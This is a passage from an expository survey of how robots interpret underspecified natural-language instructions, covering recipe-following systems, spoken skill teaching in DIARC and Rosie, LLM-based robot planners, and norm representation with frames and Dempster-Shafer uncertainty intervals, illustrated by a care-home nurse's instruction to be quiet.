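Suppose, with invented numbers, the only candidates are a tap and a bottle, and the two interpretations are otherwise identical. If the formulas that are true for the tap have a total weight of 2.0, and those for the bottle 0.5, the tap is e^(2.0 − 0.5) ≈ 4.5 times as probable as the bottle, so its probability is about 82%. The actual system also chose the tap.

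"Flip the pancake" works the same way. It contains a verb and a theme but no instrument, and the most probable instrument is a spatula. Nyga and Beetz use this example to illustrate the method, but their reported experiment covered only "fill".

### Three sentences in, ten sentences out

That experiment used only three training sentences, which were about filling a cup at the tap, putting milk into a bowl, and filling both a cup and a pot with water. The researchers then gave the program ten new instructions about objects it hadn't seen in training, such as "Fill a glass with juice" and "Pour oil into the pan". The program assigned the right meanings and roles in all ten.

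This shows that the program can generalise from very few examples, but not how reliable it is. A program that was right only 75% of the time would still get ten out of ten about once in 18 attempts. The score also covers only words that were in the sentences. Filling in missing roles is harder, and it is the problem that matters for underspecification, but the paper gives only the example of the sink for it and no score.

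Even the sink answer is weak evidence, because the only training sentence that mentions a source names the tap. The program probably could not have learned any other answer, and would presumably have sent a robot to the tap for juice as well.

Nyga and Beetz had more data available, with word meanings and roles already labeled in over 1,400 instructions covering eight common verbs. But they used only a small part of WordNet and a few formulas, because learning and inference in Markov logic networks take a lot of computation. They presented the result as a first proof of concept.

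A follow-up paper, *Cloud-based Probabilistic Knowledge Services for Instruction Interpretation*, describes a fuller model that should be able to infer that filling a kettle with water calls for a tap, while filling a cup with coffee means pouring from a pot, even though the two instructions have the same grammar. The paper's most ambitious example is "neutralize 75ml of hydrochloric acid". The robot has to infer that it needs a base, that neutralising means adding the base to the acid, and that a small, exact amount calls for a pipette. The paper treats whether a plan is sensible separately from whether it succeeds, since a robot may choose the right containers and still spill.

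A program that learns which tools people use only from instructions that name a tool might overestimate how often people use unusual ones. If Grice was right that cooperative writers leave out whatever their readers will assume, cooks will mention a tool mostly when it isn't the obvious one. Spatulas probably appear in enough pancake recipes for this not to matter, but it could matter for things so obvious that nobody writes them down.

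### BakeBot

In *Interpreting and Executing Recipes with a Cooking Robot*, Bollini, Tellex and colleagues (2013) tested whole recipes on paper and in a kitchen. Their BakeBot was a PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels, with a spatula bolted to one arm. It had five basic actions: pour, mix, scrape, preheat and bake. Each action had preconditions, which narrowed down what a sentence could mean. For example, the robot couldn't mix an empty bowl or bake anything while the oven was full. The researchers paired 45 recipes with the correct actions, and from these the program learned to estimate how well a sequence of actions fits a sentence. For each new recipe, it searched for the sequence with the best fit. It turned "Add sugar and beat to a cream" into "pour the sugar into the bowl, then mix the bowl", supplying a bowl that the sentence doesn't mention.

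On 15 new recipes, BakeBot's program found exactly the right actions for 49% of the 92 sentences, but it got the whole sequence right for only 4 recipes. Many errors came from phrases that refer to several ingredients. In one recipe, "Mix with hands" meant everything on the table, but the program poured in only the sugar. After a mistake like that, the rest of the sequence was wrong too.

In the kitchen, the researchers had BakeBot follow one recipe, for Afghan biscuits, 27 times. It finished 16 times and took an average of 142 minutes. The researchers allowed themselves to fix small problems during a run, such as the robot's fingers slipping off the oven door. Even a completed run could depart quite far from the instructions. The recipe calls for spoonfuls of dough on a greased tray, but BakeBot scraped the whole bowl onto the sheet and made one large, flat biscuit.

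The researchers had also measured out the ingredients and set them on the table in bowls, and the program had a list of what each bowl held. In a recording they studied of a person making brownies, this preparation would have removed 67% of the person's actions. If a recipe called for something that BakeBot couldn't do, such as chopping walnuts, it asked a person to do it. It didn't ask for any other reason, such as being unsure what a sentence meant.

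### Language models in the kitchen

A language model has read far more about kitchens than anyone could label by hand, which makes it an obvious replacement for hand-built dictionaries and training sets. Mavrogiannis, Mavrogiannis and Aloimonos (2023), in *Cook2LTL*, used GPT-3.5 to break unfamiliar cooking actions down into ones the robot already has. A separate program marks the verb in each recipe step, along with any words about what, where, how, when and at what temperature. If the verb isn't in the robot's repertoire, the language model receives a list of the permitted basic actions and two worked examples, and writes the new action as a sequence of basic ones. "Refrigerate the apple" becomes four steps, which the system then puts into linear temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events:

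F(ψ₁ ∧ F(ψ₂ ∧ F(ψ₃ ∧ Fψ₄)))

F means "eventually". The formula requires that ψ₁ happen at some point, that ψ₂ happen then or later, and so on.

Across 50 recipes, the robot's environment allowed 94% of the actions in the plans. The robot could therefore have attempted nearly all of the steps, but they might not have produced the dish. To test success, the researchers ran four simple tasks in a simulated kitchen where the robot knew the location of every object. They did five batches of ten runs for each task, with and without a library that stores each breakdown for later use. The table gives the average number of successes in ten runs.

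| Task | Without the library | With the library |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave the potato | 5.4 | 8 |
| Chop the tomato | 2.4 | 4 |
| Cut the bread | 9 | 8 |
| Refrigerate the apple | 7.6 | 8 |

The paper labels these figures as percentages, but they make much more sense as counts out of ten. With the library, the reported spread is exactly what you would get if every batch either succeeded ten times or failed ten times. This fits the paper's explanation that the library repeats whatever breakdown the language model produced first. The library halved the queries to the model, but it also made occasional mistakes permanent. A robot that stored its first guess about what "quiet" means would have the same problem.

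Kanazawa, Kawaharazuka and colleagues (2024) moved from simulation to a real stove in *Real-World Cooking Robot System from Recipes Based on Food State Recognition*. GPT-4, given three worked examples, translates the recipe into a sequence of ten cooking functions. A conventional planning program then adds the steps that people perform without thinking. For instance, the robot must be holding a bowl of eggs before it can pour them into a pan. Each action in the planner has preconditions and postconditions, so the planner can search for a chain of actions that leads from the current state of the kitchen to the one the recipe requires. This differs from Nyga and Beetz's work, which filled in missing things rather than missing steps. The planner's additions are more dependable than a language model's guesses, as long as somebody has described the preconditions correctly.

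A PR2 robot used this method to fry an egg in butter and to boil and then sauté broccoli. Neither dish was among the three examples. The researchers had written both recipes to fit the ten functions, left out cracking the egg, and programmed the arm movements in advance. So the experiment shows the parts can work together, but it doesn't give a success rate for ordinary recipes.

By 2025, interpreting a recipe sometimes seemed easier for a robot than carrying it out. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT rewrote a scrambled-egg recipe as much simpler steps for a robot. Most of the steps seemed easy for the robot's program to interpret, and the remaining problems were in seeing and moving. The experiment used only one recipe, and no robot cooked it.

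Larger tests are less encouraging. *SIMMER* (2026) used a simulated world to check the plans that six language models produced for 100 cooking tasks. On average, only 7.2% of the plans were free of errors, and no model reached 17%. Depending on the model, between 66% and 99% of plans contained an error that would stop the robot. Between 29% and 52% contained what *SIMMER* calls a latent failure, an error that doesn't interrupt the plan but spoils the dish or makes it unsafe. Latent failures are probably more serious, because a robot can at least detect that it is stuck. Between 20% and 45% of plans contained a mistake that the robot couldn't undo.

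An independent check on a language model's plan seems to help. In *Cooking Task Planning using LLM and Verified by Graph Network* (2025), a language model wrote plans from subtitled cooking videos. A second program tested the plans against a network of objects and actions and reported any failures to the model. A two-armed robot could carry out four of the five plans, compared with one of five when the language model worked alone. Five recipes are too few to say how large the benefit is.

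Similar evidence comes from appliance manuals, which are how-to instructions much like recipes. *Scaling Manual-Grounded Appliance Manipulation with Data Synthesis and Unified Planning* (2026) tested a robot arm on ten tasks for each of six appliances, including a rice cooker and a blender. Its system plans from the manual, then revises the next action based on what the cameras show. It completed 40% of the tasks, while GPT-5, a general-purpose model from 2025, completed 3.33%. GPT-5 got through about 19% of the work on average, so it often performed the early steps correctly. The paper suggests that it then failed where the right action depended on the state of the appliance. If so, its main weakness was keeping track of the situation rather than understanding the manual.

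Robots have also become better at long tasks. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that can make a grilled cheese sandwich or clean up a kitchen, in tasks of up to fifteen minutes. It keeps a short running summary in words of what it has already done, so that it doesn't add an ingredient twice. It learned its movements from a large amount of robot data, including demonstrations in which people steered the robot, so the written instruction only has to convey the goal. The planner in *HiMe* (2026) has an "inspect" action for finding missing information, which is a sensible alternative to guessing when the answer is nearby. One of its sample steps is to inspect the recipe to find out what it needs.

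### Why a norm is harder than a pancake

Nearly all of this work is about carrying out the action. Before any of these robots starts a recipe, somebody has decided to cook, chosen the dish and put the robot in a kitchen, so the robot never has to judge whether it is a good time to make that dish.

Recipes contain some small contexts. "When the butter is melted, add the broccoli" has the form "if C, then A", and Kanazawa and colleagues had to train their robot to recognise changes of this kind from a small number of images. But the recipe specifies what to look for, and the butter is in the pan in front of the robot and will melt within minutes. The condition "when a resident is resting" could become true in any room at any hour, and the nurse hasn't described what resting looks like.

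The systems also tend to discard the words that would mark a norm. Tenorth and colleagues accepted sentences that begin with "You should", but their program ignored those words because the robot's planning language couldn't represent them. BakeBot ignored "Do not brown; do not over bake" because it couldn't judge the colour of biscuits through an oven door. Bollini and colleagues classed "Do not overbake" as a friendly note, like "Enjoy!". Such omissions do little harm in a recipe, but a norm loses half its content without the words that specify whether the robot must, must not or may do the action.

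Where something like a norm does appear, the researchers programmed it in. In the system that Kanazawa and colleagues built, the robot can't drive to another part of the kitchen while the stove or the tap is on, and every recipe has to end with both turned off. People expect these precautions of each other in a kitchen, so they are plausible norms in the full sense, but the fried egg recipe mentions neither.

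Inferring missing roles might still help with the nurse's instruction. A program that had learned from enough care-home instructions could work out that "quiet" applies to the robot's voice and perhaps to its vacuum cleaner. But it would have less to learn from, because stated norms are much rarer than cooking instructions, of which Nyga and Beetz found about 53,000 on one website. The most probable reading is also a good guess only in ordinary cases. That is usually enough for pancakes, where a wrong guess wastes some batter. With norms, much of the difficulty lies in unusual cases, like the diabetic in the deli queue, where a robot that always chose the typical reading would often be wrong.

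## How does a robot learn a new action from spoken commands?

The other partial success Malle and colleagues acknowledged was teaching robots actions by talking to them. Unlike a web recipe, a person giving spoken instructions can answer a question when the robot gets stuck or correct a mistake on the spot. Much of the early work used DIARC, a robot control system from the laboratory of Matthias Scheutz, who also co-wrote the 2019 paper.

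### A knife with an unknown handle

In *Spoken Instruction-Based One-Shot Object and Action Learning in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, Scheutz, Krause and colleagues (2017) wanted a robot to learn a new object or action from a single instruction and use it immediately. In their method, the teacher defines an unfamiliar word using words that the robot can already link to things it can see or do. For example, defining a medical kit as a white box with a red cross and a handle on top only helps a robot that can already detect boxes, crosses, handles and the two colours.

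Their main example is "Pick up the knife by the handle", spoken to a robot that doesn't know the word "handle".

1. The speech recogniser compares the sound with the words it has stored and finds nothing similar enough. It saves the recording under the placeholder name UT1, for "unknown token 1".
2. The parser has no dictionary entry for UT1, so it guesses the grammar from the words around it. "The" needs a noun after it, so UT1 is probably a noun. The command becomes pickUp(self, partOf(UT1, knife)).
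3. The robot says "OK" and adopts this as a goal. It then searches for a place to grip on the UT1 part of the knife. Nothing in the vision system can detect a UT1, so the search fails and the action fails with it.
4. The failure prompts the dialogue system to ask, "But what is a handle?" The robot can't pronounce UT1, so it plays back the person's own voice for that word.
5. The person answers, "The orange part of the knife is the handle." The robot stores this as looksLike(UT1, partOf(orange, knife)), and the vision system now has a way to find UT1.
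6. When the person repeats the command, the robot finds the knife and then looks for orange within it. A separate program proposes many positions for the hand, and a neural network scores how likely each is to give a firm hold. The robot picks one on the orange part, closes its gripper and lifts.

The "OK" in step 3 means only that the robot could parse the sentence. A nurse who heard it might reasonably walk away before the robot detected that it was stuck.

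The answer about the orange part filled only one gap in the instruction. The person never said where along the handle to grip, from which direction to approach or how high to lift. The robot succeeded because the neural network and its existing pick-up routine supplied those details.

Scheutz and colleagues say the robot doesn't learn a general concept this way. Many handles aren't orange, and a robot with only this lesson would presumably fail to find a black knife handle. Pointing at an example has a similar problem. If someone shows the robot a red mug and says "this is a mug", it can't tell whether the colour, the shape or the use matters, and it needs more examples or explanation to rule out the colour. Likewise, a robot that saw one resident asleep under a blue blanket and heard that she was resting might take the blanket to be the important part.

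### Teaching a squat

In the other demonstration, the person says "I will teach how to do a squat", and the robot starts recording. The person then tells it to raise its hands, crouch, stand up and lower its hands, and the robot does each in turn. The person ends the lesson by saying "That is how you do a squat". The robot stores the four steps in order as a script named UT0, its placeholder for the sound of "squat". The script has a slot for whoever performs it. Both arm movements apply to all of the performer's hands because the person used the plural. A lesson on how to empty a box would also create a slot for the box, so the robot could later apply the script to a different one. When someone says "Do a squat", the robot finds the script and runs it.

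The lesson doesn't specify how deep or how fast to crouch, because the robot's existing crouching routine fixes both. Every lesson of this sort breaks down into movements that engineers have already provided. The robot can combine these movements in endlessly many ways, but it can't learn a new one from words alone. *MOMO* (2026) describes a framework that works around this limit by combining several ways of teaching. People guide the robot physically to correct its position precisely, and use language for broader changes to a skill. Its developers have yet to run a formal user study.

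The evidence from 2017 is these two demonstrations, each on a different robot and recorded in an uncut video. Scheutz and colleagues also report a "nearly 100% success rate" when they repeated the commands after the lessons, but they don't give the number of attempts. This rate measures how reliably the robot carries out what it has learned, not how often a lesson would work with a different teacher or an unfamiliar word.

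Scheutz and colleagues explain that they did not test the system more widely because their grammar allows infinitely many definitions, and nobody could try them all. They argue that trying a random sample would make no more sense than checking a correct multiplication algorithm by multiplying a few numbers. This is fair for the step that combines the meanings of known words, which does resemble arithmetic. But a lesson also depends on matching noisy recordings, guessing the grammar of new words and detecting orange under a particular light, and none of these steps comes with a proof that it works. A sample of lessons from different people would show how often the whole process works. The researchers accept that real runs matter in robotics, and they planned to develop a formal way of evaluating such systems. They have shown that this kind of learning is possible, which was their main claim.

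### When pushing a door works

The squat script contains steps but no conditions. Cantrell, Talamadupula and colleagues (2012) had already built a version of DIARC, described in *Tell me when and why to do it!*, that let the speaker state conditions too. They imagined a robot searching a dangerous building for survivors. It can enter a room through an open door but has no plan for closed ones. Its operator then learns that the fire alarm has unlatched every door, and tells the robot that it can enter a room by pushing the closed door one metre.

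The program splits the operator's sentence into three parts. In the table, q is the robot, x the door, y the room and z the place outside the door.

| Part | Words | What the robot stores |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | "if you are at a closed door" | closed(x) ∧ outside(q, x) ∧ doorconnected(x, z, y) ∧ at(q, z) |
| Action | "you push it one meter" | pushed(q, x, 1) |
| Postcondition | "you will be in the room" | in(q, y) |

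To get this far, the robot has to work out what "it" and "the room" refer to. "It" is easy, because the door is the only object that the speaker has mentioned. "The room" is harder. The word "the" suggests a room that the listener can identify, but the speaker hasn't mentioned one. The robot finds it with a rule from its background knowledge:

∀x [door(x) → ∃y, z. room(y) ∧ location(z) ∧ doorconnected(x, z, y)]

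The rule is that every door connects a room to some place outside it. If there is a door, there must be a room, so "the room" is the one behind this door. People make this inference without noticing, so a cooperative speaker leaves it out. The robot could make it only because the rule was already in its database.

The robot then adds the new action to its planning model and plans again from scratch, so it can now search rooms behind closed doors. Cantrell and colleagues demonstrated this on a wheeled robot looking for a red box. The robot didn't record that pushing the door also leaves it open. This hardly matters in a search, but it could in a care home where staff deliberately keep a door shut.

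The program handled some changes of wording, such as a different order of clauses, and most cases of "uh", but other changes caused errors. When the researchers began the sentence with "to go into a room", the program took "it" to mean the room. After "push it uh push it one meter", it stored two pushes.

A more serious difficulty appeared when the researchers asked ten untrained people to instruct the robot. The participants saw diagrams of a robot called Gogol in a hallway and read that Gogol could sense closed doors but didn't know it could get through them by pushing. They were then asked to tell Gogol how to enter rooms with closed doors. The program correctly parsed seven of the ten replies, but only half of the ten included anything that could serve as a precondition or postcondition, and none said how far to push or when to stop.

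One person said "push the door open", which is enough for a listener who knows what an open door is like. Another, apparently doubting that Gogol could tell walls from doors, told it to push on every wall it found, which might take up most of its time. Ten people are too few for reliable percentages, but the omissions are what we would expect from Grice's account. Cantrell and colleagues concluded that the system was unlikely to work with completely untrained users. They thought this was acceptable for rescue operators, who can learn what information the robot needs, but it is less acceptable for residents and their visitors.

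### Working out the conditions from the goal

If people leave the conditions out, a robot might be able to infer them. *Learning Goal-Oriented Hierarchical Tasks from Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan and Laird, 2014) describes an agent called Rosie that infers some of them. Rosie controls a robot arm that moves foam blocks around a table-top model of a kitchen. People type their instructions to Rosie rather than speaking them.

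Suppose the instructor types "Store the red cylinder" and Rosie doesn't know what "store" means. It asks for the goal, and the instructor replies that the cylinder is in the pantry and the pantry is closed. Rosie then asks for each action in turn, and the instructor tells it to open the pantry, move the cylinder there and close the pantry. Afterwards, Rosie goes back over the episode in its memory. It has a model of what each action does, so it can work out why each one helped. Closing the pantry achieves the goal only if the cylinder is already inside, so Rosie stores a rule like this:

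if storing(o) ∧ in(o, pantry) ∧ open(pantry), then close(pantry)

The letter o can stand for any object. Rosie treats whatever the command mentions as replaceable and everything else as fixed, so it can apply "store" to any block but always puts the block in the pantry. This is a sensible guess that will sometimes be wrong. Mohan and Laird point out that Rosie couldn't learn to store eggs and rice in different places, because it ignores what kind of object it is storing.

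In simulation, Rosie learned seven tasks and generalised quickly. The "place" task has 128 possible versions, depending on the object, the location and the relation between them, but after six practice episodes Rosie needed only one interaction per episode, presumably the command itself. When Mohan and Laird let it search up to four actions ahead, Rosie also worked out how to do a simple task, storing an object, given only the goal.

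Rosie needs less from its teacher than the door-pushing robot did. Cantrell's speaker had to state the conditions, while Rosie's instructor states the goal and, if necessary, gives examples of correct behaviour. But Rosie learns only tasks that can be completed. Mohan and Laird left "keep the kitchen clean" for future work because that task has no final state. The nurse's norm is more like keeping a kitchen clean than storing a cylinder. A robot that treated the norm as complete once it had checked that it was quiet could start vacuuming again a minute later.

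### Correcting a lesson

Rosie also assumes that its instructor makes no mistakes. Frasca, Oosterveld and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling Fast Instruction-Based Modification of Learned Robot Skills*, gave DIARC a way to correct a learned skill without being retaught from the beginning. In one example, a teacher forgets the last step of the squat, so the robot finishes with its arms in the air. The teacher asks the robot to describe a squat, and it lists raising its arms, crouching and standing up. He then tells it to lower its arms after standing up, and it adds the step.

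The repair works because the script is an explicit list, α₁; α₂; …; αₙ. Write α[X/Y] for the script α with Y in place of X. Inserting a new step γ after step k is then

O_ins(α, γ, k, ↓) = α[αₖ / αₖ; γ]

For the squat, k is 3 and γ is lowering the arms. Similar operations delete and replace steps, and can also edit the script's preconditions, postconditions and operating conditions (which must stay true during the action).

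In another case, a robot passes a knife by moving it straight forward and letting go, which drops it out of the person's reach. The teacher tells it to move the knife towards him instead of straight forward, so the script now works wherever the person is standing. He can also define "show me the knife" as passing it without letting go. In a further case, the robot picks up a knife but then refuses to hand it over because it has no record of holding one. Its pick-up script had no postcondition, so someone has to tell it that it is holding an object after picking it up.

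Frasca and colleagues made nine random edits to each of 50 random scripts, and all 450 results matched the same edits made by hand, so the editing software works as it should. It is less clear how well ordinary people could use it, because the instructor in the robot cases used a restricted set of phrases and, in the knife case, already knew the script. In an online study, 31 people watched videos of robots making mistakes. Between 53% and 67%, depending on the task, wanted to correct the robot by speaking. Between 77% and 93% picked the right correction from a list, but none of them had to phrase a correction that a robot then carried out.

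Some corrections will also cause new problems. If an exercise routine relies on the faulty squat to keep the robot's arms raised, repairing the squat breaks the routine. Frasca and colleagues leave this problem for future work. At least 90% of their participants wanted a robot to warn them when a change might affect its other behaviour.

### Language models as the listener

All of these systems understand only a narrow range of phrases. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* argues that agents in Rosie's tradition wouldn't work well with people who haven't learned the agents' limited language. It adds that nurses couldn't instruct Moxi, a commercial robot that makes deliveries in hospitals, in natural language at all. It proposes leaving a Rosie-like agent in charge and having a language model translate free-form speech into forms the agent can handle.

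*Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes a simulated system in which DIARC passes commands to OpenVLA, a model that turns images and instructions directly into robot arm movements. The system translates patterns inside OpenVLA into statements that DIARC can reason about.

A language model can also write the robot's program. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCHITECT, a system in which Claude Opus 4.6 is given tools for seeing and moving and writes code for a real robot arm. When the arm fails, a person explains in ordinary words what went wrong, for example that the grasp was too high. The model revises the code and saves the lesson in a library, which it reads before writing any later program.

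ARCHITECT attempted eight tasks, including closing a drawer and folding a cloth, ten times each. After up to five rounds of correction by an expert, the robot arm succeeded in 81% of runs on average. When a vision-language model supplied the corrections instead, the average was about 38%. This suggests that people were supplying details missing from both the original instruction and the models.

The library also seems to save people work. Six participants corrected the robot on two tasks, standing a cup upright on a table and standing a box upright on a shelf. Each trial needed an average of 4.67 corrections when the library was empty, but only 0.83 when it held what the same person had taught in the earlier task, and three of the six then had nothing to correct. The study was small and the tasks were similar, but Scheutz's robot couldn't have applied what it learned about the orange handle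 even to a different knife.

In *SkillComposer*, Woods and Seifi (2026) worked with beginners in a simulated caregiving setting. One language model writes a program from a typed request, and another checks the program before it runs. The check raised the success rate of programs for multi-step tasks with a person, such as feeding someone a peach and then a banana, from 2% to 98%. The full system also stores recurring sequences as new skills.

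Twelve people with little or no experience of programming or robotics then tried the full system and a plain language model. With the full system, 92% managed to rearrange objects on a table, compared with 50% with the plain model, and they needed about a third as many requests. But only 67% managed to feed the simulated care recipient with the full system, compared with 75% with the plain model, a difference of one person. Feeding often required small adjustments near the end, and the plain model responded faster.

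### Does any of this teach a norm?

The squat lesson teaches the robot how to squat, but not when or whether to do it. Nothing in the script would stop the robot from squatting in a corridor with a resident using a walking frame right behind it.

The door lesson does include a "when", but it specifies when the action will work, not when it is allowed. Suppose a robot with this lesson is outside a resident's closed bedroom door. The precondition is true, and if the robot pushes the door one metre it will be in the room, as the operator said. But the stored action has no place to record whether the robot may go in without knocking. A robot can also be allowed to enter but unable to, for example if a resident calls it in when the door is locked.

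When a condition for success is missing, the action tends to fail, and the failure can prompt the robot to ask a question, as it did with the handle. But the action may go perfectly if the missing condition is about permission. For example, when the robot enters the bedroom without permission, its sensors confirm that it is in the room, so it has no reason to ask and will learn of its mistake only if somebody objects.

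It also matters for planning. A planner treats an unmet precondition as something to bring about, like holding the bowl of eggs before pouring them. If an engineer stored "no resident is resting" as a precondition of vacuuming, a planner with the information that bright light wakes people could switch on the lights to wake a resting resident and then start vacuuming. This would meet every precondition but break the norm. Engineers could mark the condition as one that the robot mustn't bring about, but this wouldn't suit every norm. For example, if the robot may enter only after a resident has answered its knock, it should knock to get that answer.

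Some newer systems come closer to the distinction. *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (2026) describes an agent that learns to build things from a teacher's demonstrations and explanations. If it doesn't recognise a part, it asks, for example, "Is there a dumper?", and the teacher points one out. If it joins two parts that fit together physically but don't belong together, the teacher states a rule against it. The agent can therefore learn that something possible is wrong, though the rule concerns what counts as a correct model rather than how to behave among people. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses corrections in words to change the reward that a robot tries to maximise. That can capture how one user wants a task done, which isn't necessarily a norm.

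In the version of DIARC that *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) describes, the robot first works out what a command refers to and then, in a separate step, reasons about whether the command is morally acceptable. Neither the squat lesson nor the door lesson teaches the robot anything it could use in that moral reasoning.

Spoken definitions could still supply some of a norm's vocabulary. The nurse might say that being quiet means switching off the vacuum cleaner and not speaking. Scheutz's robot could learn this kind of definition if it already knew both actions. She could define "resting" by what it looks like. Both definitions would be as narrow as the one based on the orange handle, but the robot could use them when she told it the norm.

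The clearest attempt to combine a skill with a lasting restriction comes from a computer game. Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi (2026), in *CEDAR*, built an agent for Minecraft that learns skills and restrictions separately. It stores each as a finite automaton, a small machine that reads a sequence of events and accepts or rejects it. One automaton might accept sequences that end with the agent collecting diamonds. Another might reject sequences in which the agent works through the night without sleeping. If L(A) is the set of sequences that automaton A accepts, the combined controller satisfies

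L(A_skill ∩ A_restriction) = L(A_skill) ∩ L(A_restriction)

It therefore allows only what both automata allow, and the restriction applies for as long as the skill runs. It can also apply to a skill that the agent learned before anyone mentioned the restriction.

CEDAR was told to collect diamonds but sleep at night, and it did both in all five runs. Two agents that write ordinary code never did both in the same run, with or without an added check for nightfall. They sometimes treated sleep as a one-time task, or continued a long job after dark because the check hadn't run yet.

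Five runs is a small sample, and the guarantee covers only the restriction as the agent learned it, which may not be what the person meant. CEDAR's context was also easy to recognise because Minecraft reports the time of day directly. The agent can use only conditions that the game can report in this way, and a care home has no such signal for "resting".

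## How can a machine store a norm it has been told when the context was not stated?

A nurse who tells a robot "Don't vacuum in the corridor" at two in the morning may see no need to add "at night". If the robot stores her words as they stand, it will be banned from vacuuming there at any hour, which she probably didn't intend.

### A frame with four slots

Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, built a system that people can teach norms by giving it simple English sentences. It stores each norm as a frame, a data structure with named slots. One of their examples is the norm about eating on a bus:

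| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context | bus |
| Behaviour | eating |
| Evaluation | omissible (not required) |
| Prevalence | rarely |

The evaluation slot records whether the behaviour is obligatory, optional or impermissible. It can also hold a less specific entry, such as "omissible", which covers both optional and impermissible. The prevalence slot records how often people engage in the behaviour, from "never" to "continuously". The entries for context and behaviour come from NextKB, a large knowledge base that sorts everyday actions and places into kinds.

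A frame must have a behaviour and either an evaluation or a prevalence, but it doesn't need a context. Olson and Forbus took this idea from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued for treating an event as a thing in its own right, because people can mention any number of details about it. They think the same holds for norms, since a learner rarely knows all the conditions under which a norm applies.

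### From a sentence to a frame

The system handles "You should not eat on the bus" in five steps:

1. A parser turns the sentence into logical statements. There is an eating event, somebody performs it, it happens on a bus, and all of this falls under "should not". If a word has several meanings, the parser keeps them all for now.
2. Hand-written rules look for words that evaluate a behaviour. They translate "should not" as impermissible.
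3. Other rules look for the behaviour and accept only actions or states of an agent. This also removes some ambiguities. In "You can run in the park", for example, "run" can't have the meaning it has when water runs in a sink.
4. Further rules look for a place, and here they find the bus.
5. The system builds the frame and checks whether it already has one with the same behaviour and context. If it does, it adds the new sentence to the old frame as evidence.

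The translation maps "should", "must", "ought to" and plain commands to obligatory, and "can" and "may" to optional. Olson and Forbus defend the reading of "can" with Grice's principle, because a speaker who thought an action was required would have said so. The translation loses the difference in strength between "should" and "must", since both produce the same entry.

When step 4 finds no place, the system enters "Location-Underspecified", its most general concept for a location. This works well for "You should not steal", because the norm holds nearly everywhere. But "Don't vacuum" would get the same entry, even if the nurse meant only one corridor. Olson and Forbus say that a context can be "unknown or universal", and their frame stores both in the same way, so the robot can't tell from the frame whether it should ask for more detail.

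The slot also holds only places. If the nurse says "Don't vacuum in the corridor", the corridor fills the slot and nothing indicates that a time is missing. The system would probably handle "Be quiet when a resident is resting" worse. The stated context is another person's condition, so the rules would presumably extract no place and the system would store an instruction to be quiet everywhere.

Olson and Forbus tested the system on 100 sentences that state norms, which they wrote or simplified from etiquette books and websites. Half were instructions and half described what people do. They added 135 sentences that don't state norms, including near misses such as "Karli yelled in the library". The system built frames from all 100 norm sentences and, by mistake, from four of the others. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had learned, such as how often someone sings at a recital.

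This shows that the system can reliably process simple sentences of the kinds its rules cover. It is weaker evidence that the system interprets them correctly, because it used the same rules to find the behaviour and place in the questions. If it had consistently mistaken one place for another, it could still have given the expected answer. The researchers also tested conflicts leniently. After teaching the system both "You should eat in the kitchen" and "You can eat in the kitchen", they asked only whether eating there was permissible, which is true under either instruction. They didn't test whether the system could recover a context that a speaker had left out.

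### What people do and what they ought to do

Malle and colleagues count something as a norm only if enough people both follow it and demand it. Olson and Forbus treat the two conditions separately. They call a frame an injunctive norm if its evaluation is obligatory or impermissible, and a descriptive norm if its prevalence is "often" or "continuously". A frame can be one without being the other. They give the example of cheating, which most people condemn and many people do.

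One reason for separating the two claims is that they need different evidence. You can check "People never eat on the bus" by watching passengers, but you can't establish "You should not eat on the bus" that way. Some psychologists also argue that the two kinds of norm motivate people differently.

A robot has a stronger, practical reason to store how common an act is separately from whether it is forbidden. Care-home staff might often prop open a fire door even though this is forbidden. A robot that merged the two facts into one score might conclude that the rule was weak and prop the door open too. With separate slots, it can store that the act is both common and forbidden.

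A drawback of this separation is that a single speaker's "should" is enough to fill the evaluation slot. The system would therefore record one nurse's wish that the robot hum in the same form as a rule that everyone in the building insists on. It needs some way to represent how much evidence it has for each norm.

### Norms with an uncertainty interval

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle proposed such a representation in *Learning behavioral norms in uncertain and changing contexts* (2017). They attach an interval to each norm, which one can write as

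[α, β] : C → D(A)

The lower number, α, is how strongly the evidence supports the norm, and the upper number, β, is how plausible the evidence leaves it. An interval of [1, 1] means the norm certainly holds, [0, 0] means it certainly doesn't, and [0, 1] means the robot has no evidence either way. The Pepper robot described earlier also uses this notation.

These numbers measure how strong the evidence for a norm is, not how strict the norm is. A robot can be certain of a mild norm, such as greeting visitors, and unsure about a strict one.

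Olson and Forbus calculate their intervals with Dempster-Shafer theory, a relative of probability theory that can represent ignorance directly. It starts with a set of mutually exclusive answers, here obligatory, optional and forbidden. For each piece of evidence, it divides a total "mass" of 1 among these answers or groups of them. For example, "You don't have to vacuum" rules out obligatory but leaves optional and forbidden possible, so it supports the pair. Mass on the full set of three is uncommitted and represents doubt about the evidence itself.

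If a robot half trusts a statement that vacuuming is optional, the other half of its belief mass doesn't count against the statement. In ordinary probability, by contrast, a 0.5 chance that vacuuming is optional leaves a 0.5 chance that it isn't.

Two sums then give the ends of the interval. Belief in an answer is the total mass on that answer and on anything more specific. Plausibility is the total mass on everything compatible with it. To combine two pieces of evidence, Dempster's rule multiplies their masses:

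m(Z) = Σ m₁(X) · m₂(Y) / (1 − K), summing over all X and Y whose overlap is Z

K = Σ m₁(X) · m₂(Y), summing over all X and Y that have no overlap

K is the conflict, the share of the mass that falls on incompatible answers. The rule discards this share and scales up the rest so it adds to 1 again.

### Two nurses and one corridor

In an invented case, the night nurse tells the robot that vacuuming the corridor is forbidden. The robot heard her clearly and puts 0.8 on forbidden, leaving 0.2 uncommitted. The day nurse tells it that vacuuming the corridor is optional, but a tap was running, so it puts only 0.5 on optional and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. Multiplying the masses gives four results:

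| | Day nurse: optional (0.5) | Day nurse: uncommitted (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Night nurse: forbidden (0.8)** | conflict, 0.4 | forbidden, 0.4 |
| **Night nurse: uncommitted (0.2)** | optional, 0.1 | uncommitted, 0.1 |

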